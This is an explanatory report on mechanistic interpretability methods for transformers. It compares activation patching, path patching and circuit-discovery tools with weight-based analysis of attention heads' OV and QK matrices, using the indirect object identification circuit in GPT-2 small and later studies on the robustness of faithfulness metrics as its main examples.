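# Activation patching and weight analysis as independent evidence for transformer circuits

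## Circuits, attention heads and the two ways of studying them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. For language models built on the transformer, the architecture most current chatbots use, much of the field's work is a search for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers have found most known circuits through activation patching, in which they overwrite one of the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) with the corresponding activation from a different text, then measure how much the output changes.

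Researchers can also study a model's weights, the parameters set during training, which stay the same whatever text the model processes. Suppose a patching experiment leads a researcher to claim that one component copies names from earlier in a sentence to the end of it. The component's weights can show that part of this claim is right, and which part depends on how a transformer is built.

### The parts of a transformer

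A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix, $W_E$, turns each token into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every component reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions. Each layer of heads feeds into a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Finally, an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers have used for much of the work on circuits, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

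Most later work uses the description of attention in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper treats the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. The stream's final value is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs, so one can separate out what any single head contributed. The same linearity makes weights hard to interpret. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so a single entry in a head's weight matrix has no meaning of its own. Researchers can interpret weights by multiplying them through to something with a known meaning, and the obvious choice is the model's input and output tokens.

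### The QK and OV matrices

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, $d_{model}$ for its length (768 in GPT-2 small) and $d_{head}$ for the smaller dimension inside a head (64). Each head has a query, a key and a value matrix, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, all of shape $d_{head} \times d_{model}$, and an output matrix $W_O$ of shape $d_{model} \times d_{head}$. The head takes the dot product of the query $W_Q x_i$ with the key $W_K x_j$ of every position $j$ up to $i$, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. It then averages the values $W_V x_j$ with those weights and multiplies the result by $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices only ever act in pairs:

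$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

With these two products, and leaving out biases and a constant scaling of the scores, the whole head fits on one line:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\right), \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The QK matrix determines how strongly one position attends to another, and the OV matrix determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. (Some papers transpose the weight matrices and write the QK matrix as $W_Q W_K^\top$.) Both matrices are $d_{model} \times d_{model}$, but their rank is much lower than their size allows. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that $W_{OV}$ has a rank of only $d_{head}$, so a head in GPT-2 small can read from at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions and write into at most 64.

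Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the two matrices separately. They imagine running the model once and saving every head's attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring normalisation, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens. The only nonlinear step is computing the attention patterns, which uses the QK matrices, and the rest is matrix multiplication.

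That remainder gives the most direct weight test for copying. Multiplying the OV matrix by the unembedding on one side and the embedding on the other yields the full OV matrix,

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E,$$

a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in the column for "Mary" and the row for "John" is the amount by which the head raises the logit of "John" when it attends fully to "Mary". A head that copies names should have large positive entries wherever a name's column meets its own row. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens the table has some 2.5 billion entries, so researchers work with samples of it or with summary numbers, for instance from its eigenvalues.

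The table is exact only for a head that reads raw embeddings, as in a one-layer model without MLPs. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small reads a stream to which nine earlier layers have already added, and weights can't be multiplied straight through the MLPs in those layers because each MLP applies a non-linear function between its two weight matrices. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component reads it, is a smaller problem. Elhage and colleagues show that most of it folds into the neighbouring weights, leaving a single scale factor that varies with the input. For late heads, the embedding matrix only approximates what the head receives, so researchers have to check how good the approximation is.

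### A task with two names

The standard test case for circuit methods is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model must continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. It can do this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Each name was a single token, so answers could be scored without judgement.

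Their main score is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and it was positive in 99.3% of them. A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name's mean probability was 49%, since other words can also follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on its own run of the task.

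Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other metrics. It is unaffected by components that raise the logits of both names equally, such as those that only signal that a name comes next. It is also nearly linear in the residual stream, so researchers can split it into contributions from individual heads. They warn that a corrupted model often favours the wrong name, so an intervention that simply damages the model will lower that name's logit and look like an improvement.

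The split into contributions is worth writing out. Let $u_{Mary}$ and $u_{John}$ be the rows of $W_U$ for the two names, and let $n$ be the last position in the sentence. Up to the rescaling by layer normalisation, the amount that one head adds directly to the logit difference is

$$\sum_{j \le n} A_{nj}\,\left(u_{Mary} - u_{John}\right)^\top W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The attention weights $A_{nj}$ and the stream $x_j$ change with every sentence, while the unembedding rows and $W_{OV}$ stay fixed. To raise the logit for "Mary" by copying, a head must attend to "Mary" and have an OV matrix that maps "Mary" to a vector aligned with its unembedding row. The formula covers only direct effects. A head can also change the input to later heads, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that measuring such indirect effects requires intervening on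 the running model.

Wang and colleagues reported a circuit of 26 heads for the IOI task, including "name mover" heads that attend from the end of the sentence to the names and copy the ones they attend to. GPT-2 small is now a very old model, but researchers still use IOI because so much is known about it. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), which compares heads by their weights, still calls it a standard benchmark. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks the weights of the IOI heads into smaller parts with labels like "names" or "female pronouns", then ablates some parts (removes their contribution) to test whether the head's attention shifts as the labels imply.

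### Activation patching and weight analysis

Activation patching measures what a component does on inputs that the researcher has chosen. Following the procedure in Heimersheim and Nanda, one might pair the sentence above with a version that ends "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on the second sentence and saves its activations, then runs it on the original while replacing the output of one head at the last position with the saved one. The effect is how far the logit difference moves from favouring "Mary" towards favouring "John". This is repeated for all 144 heads. A head that moves the difference a long way carries something that matters for telling the two names apart. Patching does not detect what the two sentences share. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France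 is", which can locate what separates Rome from Paris but not what makes the model answer with a city. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that a patching result is evidence only about the distribution of prompts used to obtain it.

Weight analysis uses the parameters of components to infer what they can do on any input, or which of them can communicate. For the supposed name mover, that means computing how strongly the OV matrix maps each name to itself. The result covers every name in the vocabulary and sentences that nobody has tried, but it does not show whether the head attends to the name. Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their name movers, multiplying the residual stream at a name by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. They describe it as simulating a head that attends perfectly to that name. *B03 — OV / QK Decomposition*, an unsigned page from a website on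 standards of evidence for circuit claims, makes a similar point about attention. It says that the QK matrix establishes a preference independent of any input, but that only activations can establish that the model acts on that preference in a given task.

So the weights determine which computations the model can perform, and a run on a given text is the computation it does perform. The two differ in the IOI circuit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, other heads took over the copying. Some of these heads had not been moving the right name to the output before, although their weights already allowed it.

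The gap also exists within individual heads. An OV matrix may read strongly from a direction of the residual stream along which real text hardly varies, so that part of the matrix goes unused. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* deals with this by weighting each direction by how much the data vary along it before comparing what different heads read and write. This is sensible, but it gives up the method's main attraction, which was that it needed no data. Observation has the opposite weakness, because a handful of texts may show only one of a head's functions. In the model that the same paper studies, the head that attends most strongly to the previous token puts only about 60% of its attention there, and the paper raises the question of what the rest is for.

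If a head's OV matrix maps names to themselves, the head is able to copy names, but patching has to supply the evidence that it does. A mismatch between the weights and the claimed role is more informative. *Philosophy of Science*, from the same website, argues that a "name mover" whose OV matrix fails to copy names leaves a gap that no amount of behavioural evidence can close. One might answer that the mismatch could come from using the embedding to stand in for the head's input, since the embedding is a poor guide to what a late head reads. The page also calls for a measurable rule for when a head counts as a name mover. Without one, a researcher can stretch the label to fit whatever is in the weights.

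### Confirmation and corroboration

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit discovery on the IOI task under thousands of defensible settings, and the median pair of resulting circuits shared only 4% of their combined components. More patching may not settle which circuit to believe, so researchers have good reason to want a check that doesn't rely on patching.

A method family is a group of methods that share their main assumptions and so tend to fail in the same ways. In this report, confirmation means support for a claim from the same method family that produced it, and corroboration means support from a method whose errors are independent of the original method's.

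By this usage, confirmatory patching (Heimersheim and Nanda's term for corrupting everything outside a proposed circuit to see whether the behaviour survives) yields confirmation if patching also found the circuit. *Case Study*, another page of the same website, puts the main evidence for the IOI circuit in that class. It is less clear that examining the weights yields corroboration. Computing $W_{OV}$ takes no prompts, so a badly chosen prompt cannot spoil it. But the researcher usually opens a particular head's OV matrix because patching pointed there, with the word "copying" already in mind. Both methods also tend to take the single attention head as the unit of study. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that it is a natural unit, because one head can serve several unrelated roles.

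## What activation patching shows, and how stable its circuits are

Whether a head's weights can corroborate a patching result depends on what the patching established. Patching experiments differ in the text that supplies the replacement activations, the components that receive them and how researchers score the output. The same circuit can look good or poor depending on the combination of these choices, and several studies since 2024 have tried to measure the size of the effect.

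### A patching experiment on one sentence

Patching a head on the IOI sentence takes three runs: a clean run on the original, a corrupted run on the version that ends "Mary gave a drink to", and a patched run on the original with the head's output taken from the corrupted run. Dividing the change in the logit difference by the gap between the first two runs gives a normalised effect:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{clean} - LD_{patched}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupted}}$$

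An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the output, and an effect of 1 means it moved the output all the way to its value in the corrupted run. Negative values and values above 1 also occur.

Wang and colleagues report an experiment of this kind on four of the model's 144 heads at once. They call these four S-inhibition heads. The logit difference averaged 3.55 before patching and −3.16 when they took the four heads' outputs from sentences in which the two people had exchanged roles. Those corrupted sentences are ordinary IOI sentences with the answer reversed, so their own logit difference should average about −3.55. The normalised effect is therefore roughly 0.95, an almost complete reversal of the model's answer.

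Wang and colleagues then varied the corrupted sentences. With random new names in the same positions, patching the same four heads lowered the logit difference only to 2.45. With the first two names swapped and the rest left alone ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"), it fell to −0.99. They concluded that the heads pass on two pieces of information about the repeated name: where it first occurred and, with less influence on the output, which name it is. Adding 2.31 for the right position and 0.99 for the right name, and subtracting them for the wrong ones, approximated the results of all six combinations they tried, with a mean error of 7%. Patching the same heads lowered the logit difference by 1.1 with random names and by 6.7 with the roles exchanged, so the size of a patching effect is defined only relative to the two sentences being compared.

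Heimersheim and Nanda recommend searching for a circuit with corrupted sentences that differ from the clean ones in one respect, and testing a finished hypothesis with a wide set of sentences that varies everything the hypothesis covers.

### Noising, denoising and path patching

The experiment above put corrupted activations into a clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. Noising tests whether the clean activations are necessary for the model's behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run and tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two procedures can give different circuits for the same model.

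Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. The corrupted text consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so noising finds both. Denoising the neuron alone restores the completion, because its clean value already includes what the head contributed. Denoising the head alone has no effect, because the neuron still lacks "Peace", so a researcher who only denoised would miss the head. When two components do the same job and either is enough, denoising finds both, but noising one at a time finds neither, because the other still works.

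Both procedures also mix a head's direct effect with its effects through later components, and Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two. To test whether head A acts directly on head B, the researcher first records all activations on the clean and the corrupted sentence. In a third run, on the clean sentence, the researcher gives A its corrupted output and holds every other head at its clean value, so the change can reach B only through the residual stream and the MLPs. The researcher records the input that reaches B. In a fourth run, also on the clean sentence, B gets that input, everything after it computes normally, and the logit difference shows how much the route from A to B matters. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

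This takes many runs. One can patch 144 heads one by one, but a circuit can also consist of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input, and even a model with 410 million parameters has about 80,000 of them. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. If $a$ is an activation and $L$ the output metric, then to a first approximation

$$\Delta L \approx (a_{corrupted} - a_{clean})^\top \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

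where the derivative comes from a single backward pass through the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass thus give an estimate for every component in the model. The estimate is poor where the output does not change in a straight line between the two activations, for instance where a softmax has saturated.

Automated circuit discovery methods either patch edges directly or use gradients to estimate the effect of patching. ACDC patches each edge in turn and removes it if the output changes by less than a set threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks the edges by their gradient estimates and keeps the highest. Its variant EAP-IG uses gradients from several points between the original and replacement activations to reduce the estimation error.

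### How Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues searched by hand, working backwards from the output. Their corrupted sentences contained three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and no answer was correct. They first used path patching to find the heads that act directly on the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer) lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The three heads with a positive effect, which they called name movers, put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, "Mary" in the example. The more these heads attended to a name, the more they wrote in the direction of its logit, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 examples.

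The next question was why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Path patching into their queries turned up the four S-inhibition heads, and patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention back towards the first "John". Path patching into the values of these four heads led to a further group in earlier layers, and so on back to heads that simply attend to the previous token. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes:

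| Class | Heads | Role according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition by way of the position after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
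| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

Path patching showed where the steps happen and in what order. The evidence for the heads' roles came from attention patterns and from experiments designed for each class of head. For example, the duplicate token heads also attended to earlier copies of a token in sequences of random tokens. The account leaves out the MLPs. Knocking out any single MLP except the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task.

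Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they knocked out all three name movers to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, so anyone judging heads by the damage from removing them would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered. Path patching had shown their effect because it holds the other heads fixed, so those heads cannot compensate. After the knockout, the negative name movers also became less negative, and one began to favour the correct name. Wang and colleagues chose eight backup heads from those that now acted most strongly on the output, excluding heads that already belonged to another class. They describe the cut-off as arbitrary. Only four of the eight resemble name movers in normal operation. Two others attend equally to both names, and the remaining two attend mostly to the subject.

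The cause of these backups is unclear. Wang and colleagues suspect dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about backups, because in another study the backups made up for only about 70% of a missing component's effect, which left the component detectable. In the IOI circuit, much less of the effect remained visible.

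### What the 87% measures

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by ablating everything outside it. They replaced each excluded head's output with its average over sentences that followed the same template but had three unrelated names. With only the circuit intact, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which gives the often-cited figure of 87%.

Like patching, averaging removes only the information that varies among the sentences used, so the information that a name comes next remains. The 87% therefore measures the circuit's share in choosing between two names, while the averages supply the rest of the sentence processing. Setting activations to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of earlier ones, which is partly why Wang and colleagues chose averaging.

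A smaller circuit, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few heads with less clear attention patterns, scored at least as well. It has 13 heads, half the original number, and came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues still preferred the larger circuit on grounds of completeness. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should do the same damage to both. The larger circuit did well on this test when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class. But when they searched for sets that would make the test fail, they found some that made the circuit and model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The smaller circuit failed about as badly under this search.

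Some evidence also comes from outside patching. If the model finds the answer by discarding the name that occurs twice, a sentence that repeats both names should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned the subject instead. This is a prediction about unseen inputs, although they admit that someone could have thought of it without knowing the circuit.

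### The choice of ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any faithfulness score. Researchers must choose how finely to divide the model, and whether to ablate whole components, single edges or complete paths from input to output. They also choose the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. No two of the seven well-known studies that Miller and colleagues compared had made the same six choices.

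One easily overlooked choice is whether to restore a circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run or to corrupt everything outside the circuit in a clean run. Published studies have used both to test circuits, but only the first allows the clean signal to travel along connections outside the circuit. Another is whether to ablate heads or edges. The IOI study described a circuit made of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads, which leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place, including those that the circuit does not list. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to such details, and concluded that the scores reflect the method as well as the circuit.

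In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) later measured the difference between components and edges. They tested sets of edges that automated discovery had repeatedly selected in five models. Accuracy was between 12% and 62% when they kept only those edges, and between 51% and 99% when they kept every outgoing edge of the same components. The gap was widest in the largest model, at 85 percentage points, so a diagram of that model's circuit could omit most of what makes the circuit work and still get a high score.

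### Many circuits for one behaviour

If several different circuits pass the same test, the test cannot show which of them the model uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this problem in networks small enough to check every possibility. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. They then ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly. On average, each of these had 536 ways to label its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with their activations.

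They also tried the opposite strategy, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm predicts. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit-first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network had more than one valid interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four functions.

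XOR may be too easy a test, since it has only four input cases. An explanation of a language model is much more constrained, because it must account for choices among thousands of words over many sentences. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

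Bayat Makou and colleagues studied the same question in real language models. Their main task was copying, in which a model given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". They built the sequences from random words, sorted them into four bands by how common the words were in the training data, and added a fifth, mixed condition as a control. For each condition they drew three separate samples and ran ACDC on five models from Pythia, a family of open research models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

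Word frequency had little effect on which edges the circuits contained. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges, and two circuits from the same frequency band had slightly more in common than two from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges within a band and 36.6% across bands. Nearly all of the variation came from running the discovery again on a new sample. Only 21–27% of that model's edges appeared in all three extractions for the same band. Yet in all five models, the circuits did about as well on another sample's test data as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

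Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the edges that ACDC had found for only one band and added them to the edges common to all five. The added edges improved performance on other bands by 81–97% as much as on their own, which suggests that they were not specialised. The researchers interpret this as ACDC picking, more or less at random, from a set of interchangeable circuits.

A null result like this could mean that the tests were too weak, so they also trained small transformers on an artificial task in which a cue selects one of two rules. Direct ablations had already shown that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the discovery procedure detected the difference. That makes the main result more convincing, but it still applies only to edges between whole components, and the tests would have missed specialisation inside a single head. As they note, Franco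 and colleagues found that IOI circuits traced one sentence at a time fall into families according to the sentence template, so some of the variation in that task may be real.

How similar two circuits look also depends on how one compares them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. On proofs that both models got right, their ten top-ranked attention heads had an overlap of 0.67 (1 would mean identical sets), which would usually count as good evidence of a shared circuit. However, many heads had tied scores, and the ranking broke ties by head number, which favours the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu changed only the tie-breaking,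 making it random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

Two separately trained models may well use different heads, so the low figure does not show that circuit discovery failed. But the high figure was almost entirely an artefact, and a reader could not have known this without the tie-breaking rule. Overlap can also be high by chance. Extracting circuits twice from the same model gave an overlap of 0.78–0.80 between groups of connections, only slightly above the 0.75–0.77 that random selection gave for circuits of the same size in the sparse model. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to state the tie-breaking rule and the random baseline along with the extraction method.

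In the same study, Sheng and Fu ablated the components that belonged to the circuits for multi-step proofs but not to those for the single steps. In the sparse model, accuracy on the multi-step proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the single steps stayed above 99%. These components clearly matter for combining steps, even if it remains uncertain exactly which components belong to the circuit.

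Activation patching shows how much the output changes when a given activation is changed in a given way. Finding a second faithful circuit doesn't change this result. Concluding that the model performs the task using a particular circuit needs further evidence, because a different circuit may pass the same test.

### Scores that favour the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness scores can be used to choose the right circuit from among rivals. They started from published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI, and from ten small models with circuits known in advance. They swapped some of each circuit's parts for others to produce many alternatives of exactly the same size. They scored each alternative's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full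 model's. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often it gave the right kind of answer, which for most tasks meant the full model's own answer. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked when the one that scored as more faithful did worse on the second measure.

How often the score ranked the worse circuit above the better one depended heavily on the ablation. For pairs of altered IOI circuits, this happened in 6.1% of cases when the replacement activations came from other prompts, 19.5% when they were zero and 24.7% when they were averages. For greater-than, a task about completing a range of years, the rate rose from 4.4% with activations from other prompts to 53.4% with zeros, which is no better than chance. For circuits from automated discovery, the rate was 13.2% to 24.4% even with activations from other prompts, depending on the discovery method.

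Geng and colleagues also obtained their second measure by patching, always with activations from other prompts. The high rates for zeros and averages therefore partly reflect a disagreement between kinds of ablation, which Miller and colleagues had described. The comparison is cleaner where both measures used the same kind of replacement, and most of the mistakes there were small. Among the altered circuits for the four language-model tasks, the median loss from following the score was one percentage point, although 333 of the 2,879 misrankings led to losses of five points or more.

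Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit may score well because it works well with the replacement values rather than because the model relies on it. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking, on new prompts too. In 60 cases the set made up only about 5% of the groups of connections they could restore. This supports their explanation, but we cannot tell from the 96 reversals alone how easily the same treatment would overturn a correct ranking.

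### Agreement between patching methods

When noising, path patching and attribution patching all identify the same head, the three results normally rest on the same corrupted sentences and the same division of the model into heads and MLPs, and all measure importance by a change in the output. Attribution patching approximates activation patching, so agreement between the two mainly shows that the approximation was good.

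Changing the output metric adds little evidence. Geng and colleagues computed three metrics from the same patched runs: the difference between output distributions, the logit difference and the difference in probability. For circuits found by automated methods in the pretrained models, the worse circuit scored better on all three metrics in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or about 8%. Comparing the metrics would not have revealed the error in those cases.

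Bayat Makou and colleagues found that ACDC and EAP-IG selected rather different edges, with overlaps between 0.28 and 0.60. At equal size, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2–15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while ACDC's kept 79–99%. With both methods, however, circuits from one frequency band had no consistent advantage on that band. This agreement is stronger evidence than most because the methods selected different edges and made different errors, although both used the same corrupted inputs.

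Agreement of this sort is therefore close to replication, and counts as confirmation, not corroboration. It can rule out an unlucky sample, a bug or a bad gradient estimate, but not an error common to all patching. Ruling out an unlucky sample is useful because ACDC's circuits vary so much from one sample to the next. As an example of a shared error, Makelov and colleagues have shown that patching part of an activation can change the output through a normally dormant pathway. Repeating such an experiment with another metric would not expose the mistake, because the output really does change.

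## What can be read from the weights alone

Reading the weights requires no corrupted sentences or ablations, so it avoids the errors that patching experiments can share. For a single head, researchers write the OV matrix as a table of tokens, compute the table's eigenvalues, or split the matrix into singular vectors. For a pair of components, they compute a composition score, which estimates how much of the first component's output the second can read.

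### The OV matrix as a table of tokens

In the full OV matrix, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, columns stand for attended tokens and rows for the logits they affect. Elhage and colleagues searched for large entries in this matrix in one-layer models without MLPs, where it is exact. Most heads had large entries on the diagonal, which means they copy the tokens they attend to. Some copying also appeared off the diagonal. The models' tokenizer treats " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but splits "Ralph" without a space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Most people would call this copying, although the matrix entry links two different tokens.

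A second table, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, shows which tokens attend to which. Together, the two tables can predict specific mistakes. Suppose one head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". When this head attends to "keep", it adds the same column of its OV table whether the current token is "in" or "at". Only the attention weight can differ, so the head must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their models.

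Nobody can search such tables by eye for every head in a large model. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, made the search systematic by starting from lists of token pairs that share a relation, such as France and Paris for "country to capital". For a relation $R$ with a list $D_R$ of source and target tokens $(s, t)$, a head with table $M$ gets the score

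$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbf{1}\left[\,t \in \mathrm{top}_k(M_{\cdot s})\,\right]$$

The score is the share of pairs for which the target is among the $k$ largest entries in the source's column. In GPT-2 xl, Elhelo and Geva set $k$ to 1 for copying and 10 for most other relations. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%, a threshold they chose after comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones. A head can therefore count as a name copier even if it ranks the name first for only 15% of the names on the list.

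A researcher with no particular relation in mind could read the largest entries in the table, but Elhelo and Geva point out that these tend to belong to tokens with long embedding vectors and may all come from a few columns. They instead pick the tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix stretches most, measured by $\lVert W_{OV}\, e_t \rVert / \lVert e_t \rVert$ for a token with embedding $e_t$, and then read the top entries for those tokens. In GPT-2 xl the two procedures selected almost entirely different entries, with an average overlap of 0.01. Two researchers could therefore describe the same head differently, even when working from its exact weights, if they ranked the entries differently.

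### Eigenvalues as a sign of copying

Elhage and colleagues also looked for one number that would show whether a head copies. Copying maps a token to itself, and an eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector that $M$ maps to a multiple of itself, $Mv = \lambda v$. For the full OV matrix, $v$ is a weighted mixture of tokens. If its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of that mixture. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so they describe two opposed sets of tokens, such as singular and plural words. With a positive eigenvalue, attending to either set raises the logits of its own members and lowers those of the other set.

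The copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values:

$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, so their imaginary parts cancel in the numerator. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so it scores near 0. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models were clearly copying, which matched what they saw in the tables.

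The score is also cheap to compute. For any two matrices, $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so one can move $W_O$ from one part of the product to the other end. This replaces a table with 50,000 rows and columns by

$$W_V\, W_E\, W_U\, W_O,$$

which has only 64 of each in a model with GPT-2 small's head size.

A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show what the score can miss. Take the table

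$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both its eigenvalues are 1, so its copying score is 1, the highest possible. The first column does represent copying, because attending to token 1 raises token 1's logit by 1 and leaves token 2's unchanged. But in the second column, attending to token 2 raises token 1's logit by 5 and token 2's by only 1. If a head with this table attended fully to token 2, it would multiply the odds of token 1 over token 2 by $e^4$, or about 55.

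The score fails here because a matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so the 5 doesn't affect the numerator, and for this table it doesn't affect the denominator either. The table also has only one eigenvector, token 1 alone, so the eigenvalues contain no separate information about token 2. Elhage and colleagues warned of such cases and noted that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can even lower a token's logit when the head attends to that token. The last row below is an example.

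| Rows of the table | Eigenvalues | Copying score | Diagonal | Tokens that raise themselves most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 of 2 |
| (1, 5) and (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 of 2 |
| (4, 3) and (−2, −1) | 2, 1 | 1 | 4, −1 | 1 of 2 |

Elhage and colleagues also considered counting the tokens that raise themselves more than they raise any other token. This test separates the first table from the other two. They found that all of these measures indicated copying in their models, but considered none of them a full definition. They kept the eigenvalue score as strong evidence because a head is unlikely to have mostly positive eigenvalues by chance.

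The score can also be too low. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so subtracting 2 from every entry of the first table doesn't affect any prediction. But the eigenvalues become 1 and −3, and the copying score falls from 1 to −0.5. Researchers can prevent this by subtracting each column's average from its entries before computing the eigenvalues. A reported score is hard to interpret unless one knows whether they did this.

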